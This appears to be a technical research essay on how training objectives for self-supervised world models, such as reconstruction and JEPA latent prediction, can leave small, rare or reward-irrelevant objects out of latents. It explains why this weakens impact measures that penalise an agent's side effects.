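# What self-supervised world models leave out, and why it matters for measuring an AI agent's impact

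## World models, their training objectives, and side-effect penalties

In AI safety, a side effect is a change that an agent causes but that its task did not require. The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). A robot must carry a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. The robot is trained to maximize its reward, a score that depends only on where the box ends up, so it will probably knock the vase over if that is the shortest route. Its designers could penalize broken vases, but the robot could also damage electrical sockets, walls and many other things, and nobody can list them all in advance.

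One proposed remedy is an impact measure, which penalizes the agent for how much it changes the world, regardless of what changes. Computing the penalty requires comparing two descriptions of the world. Many robots and game-playing agents now learn to produce these descriptions from camera images, without labels. The descriptions are far shorter than the images and may or may not include the vase.

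### Encoders, latents and what training requires of them

*World Models* (2026), a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues, describes an influential early system in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber compressed each 64-by-64-pixel colour image from 12,288 numbers to 32. The network that compresses the image is called the encoder, and the short list of numbers it produces is called the latent. A world model is a learned model that predicts the next latent from the current one and a candidate action. It can predict many steps ahead by taking its own output as input, which lets the agent compare plans before it acts.

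Going from 12,288 numbers to 32 usually means losing something. What goes depends heavily on the training objective, and there are several in use.

A reconstruction objective adds a decoder, a second network that redraws the image from the latent. Training reduces the difference between the redrawn and original pixels, so the latent must contain what the decoder needs to redraw most of the image accurately. The Dreamer series of agents learns this way, according to the overview in *CF-JEPA* (2026).

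Latent prediction, also known as JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), has no decoder. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) trains an encoder and a predictor together. The predictor takes the current latent and the action and predicts the latent of the next frame, and the loss is the squared distance between the predicted and actual latents. An encoder that gave every image the same latent could reduce this loss to zero, so a second loss term makes the latents spread out into a Gaussian distribution.

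A contrastive objective trains the encoder to distinguish related pairs of observations, such as two nearby moments of one recording, from mismatched pairs. The latent needs only enough detail to make this distinction, so the amount it needs depends on how closely the mismatched pairs resemble the related ones.

Inverse dynamics trains the encoder so that a small network can recover an action from the latents before and after it. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, use it to favour what an agent controls and drop distractors it doesn't control. This does not guarantee that the latents keep everything the agent affects, because a robot's own change of position may be enough to recover the action, even if the latents omit a vase it knocked over. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (2021) contains a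 proof that a latent can meet this objective perfectly and still merge two states with different best actions.

Reward-based objectives train the latent to predict reward or value (future reward). DeepMind's MuZero, which plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, learned its latent by predicting rewards, values and moves, without reconstructing the board or screen. A latent trained this way only has to keep information that affects those predictions.

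Object-centric models differ in the structure of their latent, which is divided into separate parts called slots, each intended to represent one object. Designers can combine slots with several of the losses above. A vase with its own slot need not share capacity with the wallpaper, but the model may not learn to give the vase its own slot.

*Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) arranges world-model methods along a spectrum, from faithful copying of pixels to compression around a task. Kim argues that a latent should keep what its use requires and drop what interferes, so keeping more does not in itself make it better. That seems right, but the six uses Kim lists, which include planning and memory, do not include measuring side effects. A latent designed for those uses may therefore drop information needed to measure them.

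### Penalties on impact

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form of an impact measure. At each step the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁ ; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is a baseline state. The function d measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and β sets how heavily that deviation is penalized. An agent told to make an omelette still breaks eggs, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. Walking around a vase takes only a little extra time, so the penalty for breaking it is enough to make the agent go around.

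If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it did not cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' small simulated worlds, an agent with this baseline takes a dish off a sushi conveyor belt so that a customer cannot eat it. A frequent choice is therefore the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes. The deviation d can be a plain distance between states, or it can compare what the agent could still reach or achieve from each, as in relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes.

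These penalties take the state s as given, but a robot with a camera has only its latent representation. Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 that such penalties may be very sensitive to how the agent represents the state. For example, a spinning fan could count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on the representation. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, likewise say that an agent's ability to observe its side effects depends on its state representation and sensors.

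Distances between latents are already in routine use. LeWorldModel picks its actions by minimising the squared distance between the latent it predicts for the end of a plan and the latent of a goal image. Replace the goal with a baseline, turn the distance into a penalty, and the result is about the simplest impact measure a world model can support. Its weakness fits on one line:

if enc(whole vase) = enc(broken vase), then d(enc(whole vase), enc(broken vase)) = 0.

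This holds for any distance d, and raising β does not help because β multiplies zero. If the latents differ slightly, a penalty proportional to the difference is still small.

*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) defines a property, faithfulness, that would rule the problem out. A world model is faithful if predicting in the latent space agrees with encoding what really happens next, and if the map from states to latents is injective, meaning that no two states share a latent. An impact measure requires less than this. The encoder can merge states that differ only in how dust is arranged, but it has to separate states that differ in impact-relevant variables, the features that the agent can change and that people may care about, whether or not the reward depends on them.

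### What a probe can show

Researchers use a probe to find out whether a latent contains information about the vase. They freeze the encoder, train a small predictor to predict one variable from the latent alone, and test it on images it was not trained on. The most common kind of probe is linear, which means it computes a weighted sum of the latent's numbers.

A linear probe can fail to recover information that the latent fully contains. Suppose that two of the latent's numbers have the same sign whenever the vase is whole and opposite signs whenever it is broken. The sign of their product shows whether the vase is whole, but no weighted sum of the two numbers separates the cases. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider deliberately produced this effect in CartPole, a simulation in which a cart has to swing up a pole, by passing the true state through a nonlinear scrambling that loses no information.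 Linear probes then did poorly, but nonlinear probes still recovered the full state. Linear probes work when the latent is a linear function of the true variables, a condition that *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) describes.

The kind of probe can change which model looks better. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) compares a faster variant of LeWorldModel with the original on PushT, a task where an agent pushes a block into place. Linear probes recovered the block's angle more accurately from the original, but the variant had the clearer overall advantage when the probes were small neural networks.

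When a linear probe fails, it makes sense to try a stronger one. If that fails too, it becomes much more likely that the representation lacks the information. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) reports such a case with DINOv3, a pretrained image encoder. The readout of a physical quantity got worse in the high-intensity part of the data, and neither a two-layer network nor a small Transformer fixed the problem.

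Successful probes also need careful interpretation. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that, given enough features, a linear probe can read out almost any smooth target from even a random nonlinear network. A high score therefore does not prove that training singled the variable out. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) raises the concern that a very flexible probe's score may reflect the probe's own power. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes control tasks as a check on this, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider compare their probes with ones they trained on shuffled answers. A probe can also score well by relying on a correlated variable. For example, if every vase in the recordings breaks while the robot stands in one corner, a probe can predict whether the vase is broken from the robot's position.

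The most awkward result for impact measures is that a probe can apparently read a variable from a latent that is not well organised for planning. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares variants of one world model on PushT. Among the four whose latents had not collapsed, probe scores differed by less than 0.03 in R², the share of variation that a probe explains, but task success ranged from 49 to 93 percent. A side-effect penalty based on latent distance could have the same problem, because breaking a vase might hardly change that distance even when a probe can detect the vase.

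### Which features the task protects

Work on control sorts features by two questions: whether the agent can change them, and whether the reward depends on them. In the definitions of Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, a feature is controllable if its next value depends on the agent's action and exogenous if it evolves independently of it. It is relevant if it determines the reward, and with it the best action. In the room with the vase, the four combinations look like this:

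| | Reward-relevant | Reward-irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| **Controllable** | the box | the vase |
| **Exogenous** | a door on the route that other people open and shut | clouds outside the window |

Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) used the same grid earlier, in *Denoised MDPs*. In their example, a person opens a curtain to let in sunlight and scares away a bird. The curtain is controllable and relevant to the goal, the weather is relevant but not controllable, and a distant plane is neither. The bird is controllable but irrelevant, and they write that this kind of information "can be safely discarded".

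Liu, Huang and colleagues, in *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* (2023), dispute part of this. They argue that a policy needs everything relevant to reward, whether or not the agent can control it. A driver, for example, has to react to surrounding cars without controlling them. They agree with Wang and colleagues about the bird's cell. Their own examples for it are the music in the car and the position of its ornaments, which they call "unrelated to policy optimization".

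That advice is correct for maximising reward, but the frightened bird is a side effect in the same sense as the vase, and these methods aim to discard everything in the cell that matters most for an impact measure. Wang and colleagues describe a variant of their method that removes only exogenous features and would keep the bird. They also say that reconstruction keeps all four cells, because a single latent then has to compress everything in the image, but this depends on the latent having enough capacity.

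The columns in the table are less distinct than they look. Liu and colleagues count a feature as relevant if it affects reward through any chain of causes, so a vase belongs in the same column as the box if its spilled water later makes the robot slip. Training on reward then puts some pressure on the model to represent the vase. The model is still at risk of leaving out objects whose damage never affects the robot's reward.

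### Small, rare, or irrelevant to reward

A vase can be missing from a latent for three different reasons, which are easy to confuse because all three may well apply to a real vase.

A vase that covers 3 by 3 pixels of a 64 by 64 colour image accounts for 27 of the image's 12,288 numbers, or about 0.2 percent. A decoder that shows bare table in place of the vase barely increases the average pixel error.

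A vase may be rare in the training data, or may rarely break there. Training losses are averaged over recordings, so an event that occupies one frame in ten thousand contributes very little. Maes and colleagues allow training data from any behaviour, expert or exploratory, as long as it sufficiently covers the dynamics of the environment. Recordings in which no vase breaks do not meet that condition for vases.

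A latent trained only to predict reward can also omit something because the reward doesn't depend on it, no matter how large it is or how often it occurs. For example, it can omit a vase as tall as the robot, even if one is broken every day.

These properties need different remedies. A loss that gives extra weight to small regions addresses size, and more varied recordings address rarity, but neither would make a model trained only on reward retain information about the vase. Training on reward can, however, preserve a small object that reconstruction might lose, such as a key that covers a few pixels but opens the only door to the goal. An experiment that varies only size, rarity or relevance to reward doesn't show the effects of the other two.

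## Theory: why reconstruction drops small and rare objects

When a decoder redraws a scene without its vase, the resulting error is easy to calculate. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1, that the vase covers n of the image's numbers, and that each of these differs by c from the bare table the decoder draws instead. Leaving out the vase then adds

n × c²

to the squared error, which is the vase's area times its squared contrast. Nothing else about the vase affects this number, including whether anyone would mind if it broke.

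The vase of 3 by 3 pixels from the previous section covers 27 of 12,288 numbers. At a contrast of 0.5, omitting it adds 27 × 0.25 = 6.75 to the squared error. If a passing cloud darkens the whole image by 0.05, which most people would barely notice, a decoder that misses the change adds 12,288 × 0.0025 = 30.7, more than four times as much. If the latent has room for only one of the two, training on reconstruction favours the lighting. Omitting a glass vase with a contrast of 0.1 adds only 0.27, because halving the contrast reduces the error as much as cutting the area to a quarter.

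Drawing the vase in the wrong place produces a larger error than leaving it out, because the decoder is then wrong in two places, for a total of 13.5. *Improving Image Autoencoder Embeddings with Perceptual Loss* (2020) gives an example in which a perfect copy of an image, shifted sideways by one pixel, has a larger squared error than a flat image in the average colour. A rough position for the vase is therefore of little use to the decoder. It needs the exact position, which takes up room in the latent.

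### The variance threshold

In the simplest autoencoder, the encoder and decoder are linear, so each multiplies its input by a matrix. If the latent has k numbers, the best such autoencoder keeps the k principal components of the training images. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) starts from this known result. Principal components are the directions in which the images vary most. A direction is a pattern of pixel changes, such as the whole image getting darker or the vase's pixels changing from whole to broken.

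Variance depends on how often the pixels change as well as how much. If breaking the vase changes the image by a squared error of A, and the vase is broken in a fraction q of the frames, the variance in that direction is q(1 − q)A. For A = 6.75, this gives 1.69 if the vase is broken half the time and 0.067 if it is broken in 1 percent of frames. If the vase never breaks, the variance is zero, but the decoder can still draw it perfectly because it can draw the same vase every time without using the latent. An accurate reconstruction of a vase is therefore weak evidence that the latent would change if the vase broke.

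Dreamer and many similar agents use a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution for each latent number instead of a single value. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² / (2σ²) + KL

where x is the image and x̂ the redrawn image. The decoder's noise variance, σ², sets how large a pixel error the model treats as ordinary noise. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the encoder's distributions are from a fixed standard Gaussian. It acts as a price on information, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and it is zero for a latent number that ignores the image.

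Lucas and colleagues solved the linear case exactly. For a direction with variance λ, the best decoder weight has size √(λ − σ²) if λ is greater than the decoder's noise variance σ², and zero otherwise. The model therefore encodes a direction only if its variance exceeds the noise variance, and treats any smaller variation as noise. This leaves some latent numbers unused, which researchers call posterior collapse. The collapse can happen without the KL term that many had blamed for it. Lucas and colleagues found the same collapsed solutions in probabilistic principal component analysis, an older model that they could fit by its exact likelihood.

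Many designers multiply the KL term by a weight β. Wang and Ziyin (2022) prove in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* that the threshold then becomes βσ². It's easy to raise this threshold by accident. If code averages the squared error over 12,288 numbers but sums the KL term, it divides the total squared error by 12,288 instead of 2σ², which in effect sets σ² to 6,144.

### Reverse water-filling

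The same threshold appears in rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that studies how few bits can describe something to a given accuracy, so it isn't specific to neural networks. Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Rate Distortion Theory*, consider several independent Gaussian quantities with different variances and look for the shortest description that keeps the total squared error within a limit.

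The solution, reverse water-filling, sets one level for all the quantities. Any quantity whose variance exceeds the level gets ½ ln(variance / level) nats, just enough to bring its error down to the level, and the rest get none. For example, with a level of 0.5, a quantity with variance 4 gets 1.04 nats, one with variance 1 gets 0.35, and one with variance 0.25 gets none. If the quantities are correlated, as pixels are, the same rule applies to their principal components. Setting the level to σ² gives exactly the linear VAE's allocation.

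For Gaussian data, the best possible code under squared error leaves out the vase whenever its variance is below the level, so neither a better encoder nor longer training would bring it back. Recovering it would require changing something else, such as the loss, the information budget or the data.

### A worked example

Real images are not Gaussian. A clear example is an object that can be in many places but only one at a time, and this case is simple enough to work through by hand.

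In a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels with a plain background, a 2-by-2-pixel object with a contrast of 0.5 sits in one of 256 places on a 16-by-16 grid. Leaving it out adds 4 × 0.25 = 1 to the squared error, or 1/(2σ²) nats to the VAE's loss. Encoding its place adds ln 256, or about 5.5 nats.

- At σ² = 1, encoding the place saves 0.5 nats and costs 5.5, so the best model drops the object.
- At σ² = 0.05, it saves 10 nats for the same 5.5, so the best model keeps it. The two sides balance at a noise variance of about 0.09.

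If the object appears in only 1 percent of frames and σ² stays at 0.05, the expected saving falls to 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 nats per frame. Encoding the object's place when it is present takes 0.01 × 5.5 = 0.055 nats per frame on average. The latent must also encode whether the object is present, which takes another 0.056 nats, the entropy of an event with a probability of 1 percent. The total is about 0.11 nats, slightly more than the saving, so the best model drops the object again. At σ² = 0.04, the saving would be 0.125 nats and the best model would keep the object.

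Making the object a hundred times rarer therefore only halves the noise variance below which the model keeps it. An efficient code uses very little information on frames without the object, so as the object gets rarer, the average information needed to encode it falls almost as fast as the resulting reduction in reconstruction error. A linear model cannot do this, because it has to spread the moving object's variance over 255 directions. Each direction has a variance of only 1/256, which shrinks in proportion to how often the object appears. The table shows the noise variance below which each kind of model keeps the object.

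| | Object in every frame | Object in 1% of frames |
|---|---|---|
| Linear VAE | 0.0039 | 0.000039 |
| Efficient nonlinear code | 0.090 | 0.045 |

So the linear theory is too pessimistic about small moving objects, and much too pessimistic about rare ones. But the lower row holds only if training finds the efficient code, which it may not. When only one frame in a hundred is useful, the network gets little training in encoding the object. A nonlinear encoder is also not enough by itself. Lucas and colleagues point out that the optimum stays the same as long as the decoder is linear.

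An object's features can also enter the latent one at a time. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) trained a model to draw white shapes on a black background. The model received each shape's position, size, form and rotation through a channel whose capacity was gradually raised from 0.5 to 25 nats. At 3.1 nats, the drawings got only the position right. Size was right by 7.3 nats, form by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. This order makes sense under pixel error, since a shape drawn a few pixels off misses much of its target. It is a problem for a side-effect penalty, because a latent could hold the vase's position and still leave out a crack in it.

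### Useful features with little variance

Dropping low-variance directions can discard useful information. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) trained image classifiers on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs sorted into classes, after removing some of the photographs' principal components. The classifiers reached 45 percent accuracy with only the top components, which explain 90 percent of the pixel variance, and 55 percent with only the bottom components, which explain about 20 percent.

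The part of the image that contributes least to squared error was thus more useful than the rest for recognising what the photograph showed. But for datasets of images without backgrounds, the top components worked well for both reconstruction and recognition. The mismatch grew with cluttered backgrounds, finer distinctions between classes and higher resolution. A household robot working from camera images is likely to face all three.

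Balestriero and LeCun found that autoencoders learn the high-variance components first and the others exponentially more slowly. Features useful for recognition keep improving long after the reconstructed images look good, so a designer who judges by the images may stop training too early.

One of their experiments compares two autoencoders with the same architecture, trained on photographs from ten classes. One learned only to reconstruct, while the other also had to let a classifier read the class from its latent. Their reconstruction errors were the same, both in training and on new images, but for a given error the classification accuracy could be anywhere from 50 to almost 90 percent. A designer can therefore infer very little from a low reconstruction error about whether a particular low-variance feature is in the latent. The second autoencoder gained its extra features with almost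 no increase in reconstruction error, but it needed class labels to do so, and an impact measure would have to work for objects that nobody has labelled.

The experiments show that valuable information can have low variance, but they concern the main subject of a photograph, which usually fills a fair part of the image. They do not measure how often autoencoders lose an object a few pixels wide, although the squared-error argument applies even more strongly to such an object because it contributes so little to the error. Okada and Taniguchi (2020), in *Dreaming*, blame this weak error signal for the small objects that vanished from the Dreamer agent's reconstructed images.

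### When latent prediction does better

A model without a decoder has no pixel error, so the n × c² argument does not apply to it directly. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when this is an advantage. It compares two linear models that learn from randomly altered versions, or views, of each image. The reconstruction model reconstructs the original image from a view. The joint-embedding model, a form of latent prediction, is trained to give two views of the same image similar latents, with a constraint that prevents it from giving every image the same latent.

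Each image in their analysis combines a few useful directions with some nuisance directions, such as those for a changing background. The alterations add random variation of strength α along the nuisance directions. They ask how large α must be, with unlimited data, for the encoder to keep only the useful directions.

Their general conditions are long, but they become simple if the views differ only along the nuisance directions. Let g be the largest nuisance variance and s the variance of the weakest useful direction. The requirements are then

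reconstruction: α² > g/s − 1

latent prediction: α² > 0

If the nuisance is weaker than every useful direction, g/s is less than 1 and reconstruction succeeds without alterations, while latent prediction still needs some. If the strongest nuisance has ten times the variance of the weakest useful direction, reconstruction needs α to be greater than 3, while latent prediction works with any positive α. In the general result, too, reconstruction is less demanding when nuisances are weak and latent prediction is less demanding when they are strong. More data can't make up for badly chosen alterations in either method, though it can for a model trained on labels.

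Van Assel and colleagues found a similar difference in deep networks. As they increased the corruption of photographs from mild to severe, classification accuracy fell by an average of 25 percent for a masked autoencoder, which learns by redrawing hidden parts of an image. It fell by 10.5 percent for DINO and 12.4 percent for BYOL, which are both joint-embedding models.

Latent prediction can do better than reconstruction on a low-variance vase against busy wallpaper, because in the simple version above it keeps a direction that stays the same across views, however small its variance. But it doesn't protect the vase if the alterations affect it. Random cropping, a common alteration, can easily cut a small vase out of one view while leaving it in the other. The vase then behaves like a nuisance, and by the second condition even a slight disturbance is enough to rank it below everything that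 stays the same across views.

World models usually predict the next moment instead of a second view of the same one, so the features they learn depend on what can be predicted. In *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, Littwin, Saremi and colleagues find that deep linear models trained by latent prediction favour features with high regression coefficients, roughly those that best predict their counterpart in the other input. Predicting the next frame in pixels would not bring the same benefit. *VJEPA* (2026) hypothesises that a linear model trained this way has to track any distractor that persists from frame to frame, and so wastes capacity on its texture.

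Reconstruction is not always the wrong choice. *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) compared models in a setting with linear dynamics and a known true state, and found that a gated predictive autoencoder did better than JEPA. The paper warns that even in a setting this simple, it is easy to conclude too soon that reconstruction losses are always harmful.

### What could bring the vase back

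Lowering the decoder's noise is the most direct remedy the theory offers, and it partly works. Lucas and colleagues trained nonlinear VAEs with 200 latent numbers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and measured what share of those numbers carried almost no information. The share was about 90 percent with σ² fixed at 10, 27 percent at 1, 3 percent at 0.1 and zero at 0.01. (They had rescaled the pixels, so these σ² values are not comparable with those in the worked example.) But the model's overall fit to the data was much worse at the lowest settings.

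Lucas and colleagues recommend learning σ² along with the model's other parameters. In the linear case, this prevents training from getting stuck at collapsed solutions. In their deep networks, 23 to 74 percent of the latent numbers still went unused, depending on the initial value of σ². Wang and Ziyin prove that, for some datasets, even the best solution with a learned σ² is complete collapse unless the designer also sets β below 1. The latent numbers that are used may also not describe the vase. With lower noise, the model encodes every direction above the new threshold, and in a cluttered room most of these directions may describe the wallpaper.

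A longer latent has similar limits, because it does not help retain a direction that is below the noise threshold. When Lucas and colleagues fixed the noise at the value that suited 50 components, adding components improved the fit at first but worsened it beyond about 200. With low enough noise, extra length does help, and Balestriero and LeCun expect a large enough autoencoder to learn both the high-variance features and the useful ones. The required length grows with the image's resolution and the complexity of its background. On TinyImageNet, by their linear measure, the latent had to be as long as the image itself before reconstruction retained everything the classifier needed, which would mean no compression.

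There is some evidence that thresholds from linear models are informative about the networks that agents use. Wang and Ziyin trained nonlinear VAEs on MNIST, raising β step by step, and the linear thresholds roughly predicted the β at which each latent dimension would drop out. Balestriero and LeCun prove that a powerful nonlinear encoder behaves like the linear model at the start of training, whatever the decoder. The two can diverge later in training, and the table above shows how large the difference could become for a rare object.

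Designers can also change the task. Balestriero and LeCun prove that adding Gaussian noise to the input and training on the clean image does not change which features a linear autoencoder learns, whereas hiding patches of the image can help. The best patch size varied between datasets, and on one set of digits most kinds of masking made the results worse. Another option is a perceptual loss, which typically compares images by the responses of a previously trained network. This could give a small vase more weight in the loss, but only if that network responds to it.

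The last option is to change the weights in the loss. In the particle physics images used in *Deep Learning as a Parton Shower* (2018), most pixels are empty, so plain squared error favours drawing nothing. The paper's loss gives the active and empty regions equal weight, however few pixels are active. *TOGBench* (2026) similarly gives more weight to the regions inside objects' bounding boxes for image generators that draw aerial scenes. In the worked example with σ² = 1, multiplying the error on the object's pixels by a little over 11 would be enough to keep the object.

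Both methods depend on knowing where the important pixels are. In the physics images, they are the ones that aren't empty, and in the aerial scenes, the boxes are part of the input. In a robot's camera image, every pixel shows something, and objects like the vase don't come with boxes. Designers could draw boxes around the objects they think of, but an impact measure also has to cover the objects they didn't think of.

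## Theory: what predicting the next latent keeps and discards

Whether a model trained by latent prediction encodes a small vase depends on how predictable the vase's next state is and how much the vase helps to predict other things. Covering few pixels does not by itself make the vase less likely to be encoded, because the model does not reconstruct the image.

### The JEPA loss and SIGReg

Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, write the JEPA loss as

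E‖g(f(xₜ)) − f(xₜ₊₁)‖² + λR

Here xₜ is the observation at time t, f is the encoder, g is the predictor, and E is the average over pairs of consecutive observations. The regulariser R penalises latents whose distribution differs from a chosen one, and λ sets its weight. In a world model for an agent, g also receives the action.

In a JEPA, the encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target. An encoder that leaves out the vase therefore removes it from the target too, and the predictor never has to predict it. With a reconstruction loss, leaving out the vase always increases the error, because the target is the image itself, which training cannot change. The JEPA regulariser only requires the latents to vary, and variation from anything in the images satisfies it.

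LeWorldModel (Maes and colleagues) is the standard current example. It encodes each frame of 224 by 224 pixels as 192 numbers and is trained with a regulariser called SIGReg (Sketched Isotropic Gaussian Regularization). SIGReg projects a batch of latents onto 1,024 random directions, giving one number per image for each direction. The Epps–Pulley test then measures how far the numbers for each direction are from a standard Gaussian distribution. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, a distribution is a standard Gaussian if its projections in every direction are, so averaging the test over many directions approximates a check on all 192 numbers together. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) introduced SIGReg to replace a collection of earlier safeguards.

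SIGReg changes the arithmetic of the previous section. Suppose that one latent number tracks one feature, and that the feature's values in consecutive frames have a correlation of ρ. SIGReg pushes that number towards a variance of 1, however large or small the feature is in the image. The best linear prediction of its next value then has an expected squared error of

1 − ρ²

A feature that takes a new random value in every frame adds 1 to the prediction error, one with ρ = 0.9 adds 0.19, and one that never changes within a recording adds nothing. The vase's area and contrast do not appear in the formula, but they still matter in practice because the encoder has to learn to detect the vase.

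LeWorldModel keeps some things much better than others. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, Maes and colleagues' nonlinear probes recovered the gripper's position almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.998) but its rotation poorly (0.213). Similar probes recovered the rotation from DINO-WM, a world model built on a large pretrained image encoder, with a correlation of 0.917, so the images did contain that information.

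Maes and colleagues also altered recordings partway through and measured the gap between what the model predicted and what the recording then showed. The gap grew significantly in all three environments when an object jumped to a random place. When an object abruptly changed colour, the increase was smaller and not statistically significant. This gap resembles an impact measure that uses the predicted state as its baseline, and such a measure would have given only a very small penalty for repainting the object.

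### The bias towards slow features

A feature that stays constant within a recording can be predicted without error, so a latent could fill up with such features. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) constructs a case where this happens. Each video has a background of random noise that stays fixed within the video but differs between videos. The encoder copies some of the noise values into the latent. The next latent is identical to the current one, so a predictor that always predicts no change has zero error. The latents also vary between videos, which satisfies the regulariser. The total loss is therefore zero, even though the latent contains no information about anything that moves.

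They tested this with videos of a dot that moved according to the actions. When the background changed in every frame, every training method preserved the dot's position. When the background was fixed within each video, both JEPA variants lost the dot. Reconstruction still worked with backgrounds up to 1.5 times as bright as the dot.

In another experiment, each video contained three dots, each in its own colour channel. One followed the actions, one moved at random, and one stayed still at a position that varied between videos. The model predicted the later latents from the first frame and the actions. A linear probe then estimated each dot's position from the predicted latents. The table gives the probe's error as a fraction of the picture's width. VICReg is a JEPA with a variance and covariance regulariser, and SimCLR is a contrastive version.

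| Training | Dot that follows the actions | Dot that moves at random | Dot that stays still |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| JEPA with SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| No training | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |

The VICReg model did worse on the controlled dot than an untrained network did, even though its predictor received every action. The inverse dynamics model kept information about the controlled dot but lost information about the still one.

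A vase that stands in a different place in each recording resembles the still dot, so a bias towards slow features should help keep it. But the vase competes for the latent's 192 numbers with wallpaper, furniture and lighting, which are just as still and contain far more detail, easily enough to fill them all. Reconstruction kept both useful dots, but with a plain background and a latent of 512 numbers, which are close to ideal conditions.

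Sobal and colleagues' construction shows that a useless encoder can reach zero loss for one kind of noise and one kind of regulariser. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *H-JEPA*. If the background varies continuously between recordings and can be identified from a single frame, some function maps it to latents that exactly match the regulariser's target distribution. These latents never change within a recording, so the prediction error is also zero. The argument applies to every regulariser that depends only on the distribution of individual latents, including SIGReg.

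They also prove that the prediction error can reach zero only if the current latent and the action fully determine the next latent. The background meets this condition, and so does the position of an arm that moves exactly as commanded. The loss therefore does not determine which of the two the latent will contain, which depends on how training proceeds.

Zhang and colleagues trained action-conditioned models with SIGReg on DROID, a collection of recordings of real robot arms in many scenes, and the latents mostly encoded the background. In all 15 runs, replacing the true actions with those from another recording eventually changed the model's predictions by less than 5 percent. In the runs longer than 50 epochs (passes through the data), changes within a recording accounted for less than 2 percent of the variance of the latents. Such a model is no use for measuring impact, because it predicts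 nearly the same future whatever the robot does.

Adding an inverse-dynamics loss prevented this collapse, because a model cannot recover the robot's actions from a latent that never changes. Another remedy, rewarding the model when its latents change over time, kept the predictions sensitive to actions, but the resulting plans were not clearly better than doing nothing.

The collapse occurs only when scenes vary between recordings. If every recording has the same background, the variation that SIGReg requires has to come from some other feature. Zhang and colleagues did not need an inverse-dynamics loss for their simulated tasks with a fixed camera. LeWorldModel's success in similar simulations is therefore weak evidence that it would work for a robot trained in many different homes.

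### Persistence in linear models

A feature can be predictable without being slow. In *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022) analyse a world with finitely many states, where a linear encoder assigns k numbers to each state. Their model avoids collapse without a regulariser because training finds the best predictor before each encoder update and treats the target latent as fixed during the update. The k features then keep their lengths and the angles between them throughout training, so they cannot merge into one.

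Under some conditions, training moves the encoder towards the leading eigenvectors of the transition matrix, which lists the probability of moving from each state to every other. An eigenvector here is a feature whose expected next value is its current value multiplied by a constant, the eigenvalue, and the leading ones have the largest absolute eigenvalues. For a lamp that switches between on and off with probability p in each frame, the eigenvalue is

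1 − 2p

A lamp that rarely switches (p = 0.01) has an eigenvalue of 0.98, and one that is on or off at random (p = 0.5) has an eigenvalue of 0. At p = 0.9 the eigenvalue is −0.8, which is large in absolute value, so this lamp ranks above the random one in the analysis even though it switches in most frames.

The regression coefficients in Littwin and colleagues' analysis behave the same way. The coefficient for predicting the lamp's next state from its current one is also 1 − 2p, and it doesn't change if the lamp becomes fainter. Littwin and colleagues found this preference for high coefficients in a setting where JEPA and reconstruction learn similar representations, so it concerns how training proceeds more than what the model ends up learning.

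The analysis by Tang and colleagues requires a symmetric transition matrix, in which each change is as likely as its reverse. Its guarantee therefore does not cover irreversible changes, such as breaking a vase, which an impact measure most needs to catch. Even when the matrix is symmetric, training may stop before it reaches the leading eigenvectors.

### Predictive closure

In all of these accounts, whether the latent should keep a feature depends only on that feature's own behaviour. Levy and colleagues argue that this is a mistake when features help to predict each other. Their example is a traffic light that changes at random. Its next colour can't be predicted, so under a feature-by-feature account the latent should omit it. But its current colour shows whether a waiting cyclist will ride or stop next, so if the latent includes the cyclist but omits the light, the cyclist becomes unpredictable.

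Their theorem therefore concerns sets of features. Let S be a set of features and Yₜ(S) their values at time t. A set is feasible if some encoder can represent all of it and its values have the same entropy as the latent, which means roughly that the set exactly fills the latent's capacity. An ideally trained encoder represents the feasible set that maximises

I(Yₜ(S); Yₜ₊₁(S))

where I is mutual information, the amount that the set's present values reveal about its own next values. Levy and colleagues call this set the predictive closure.

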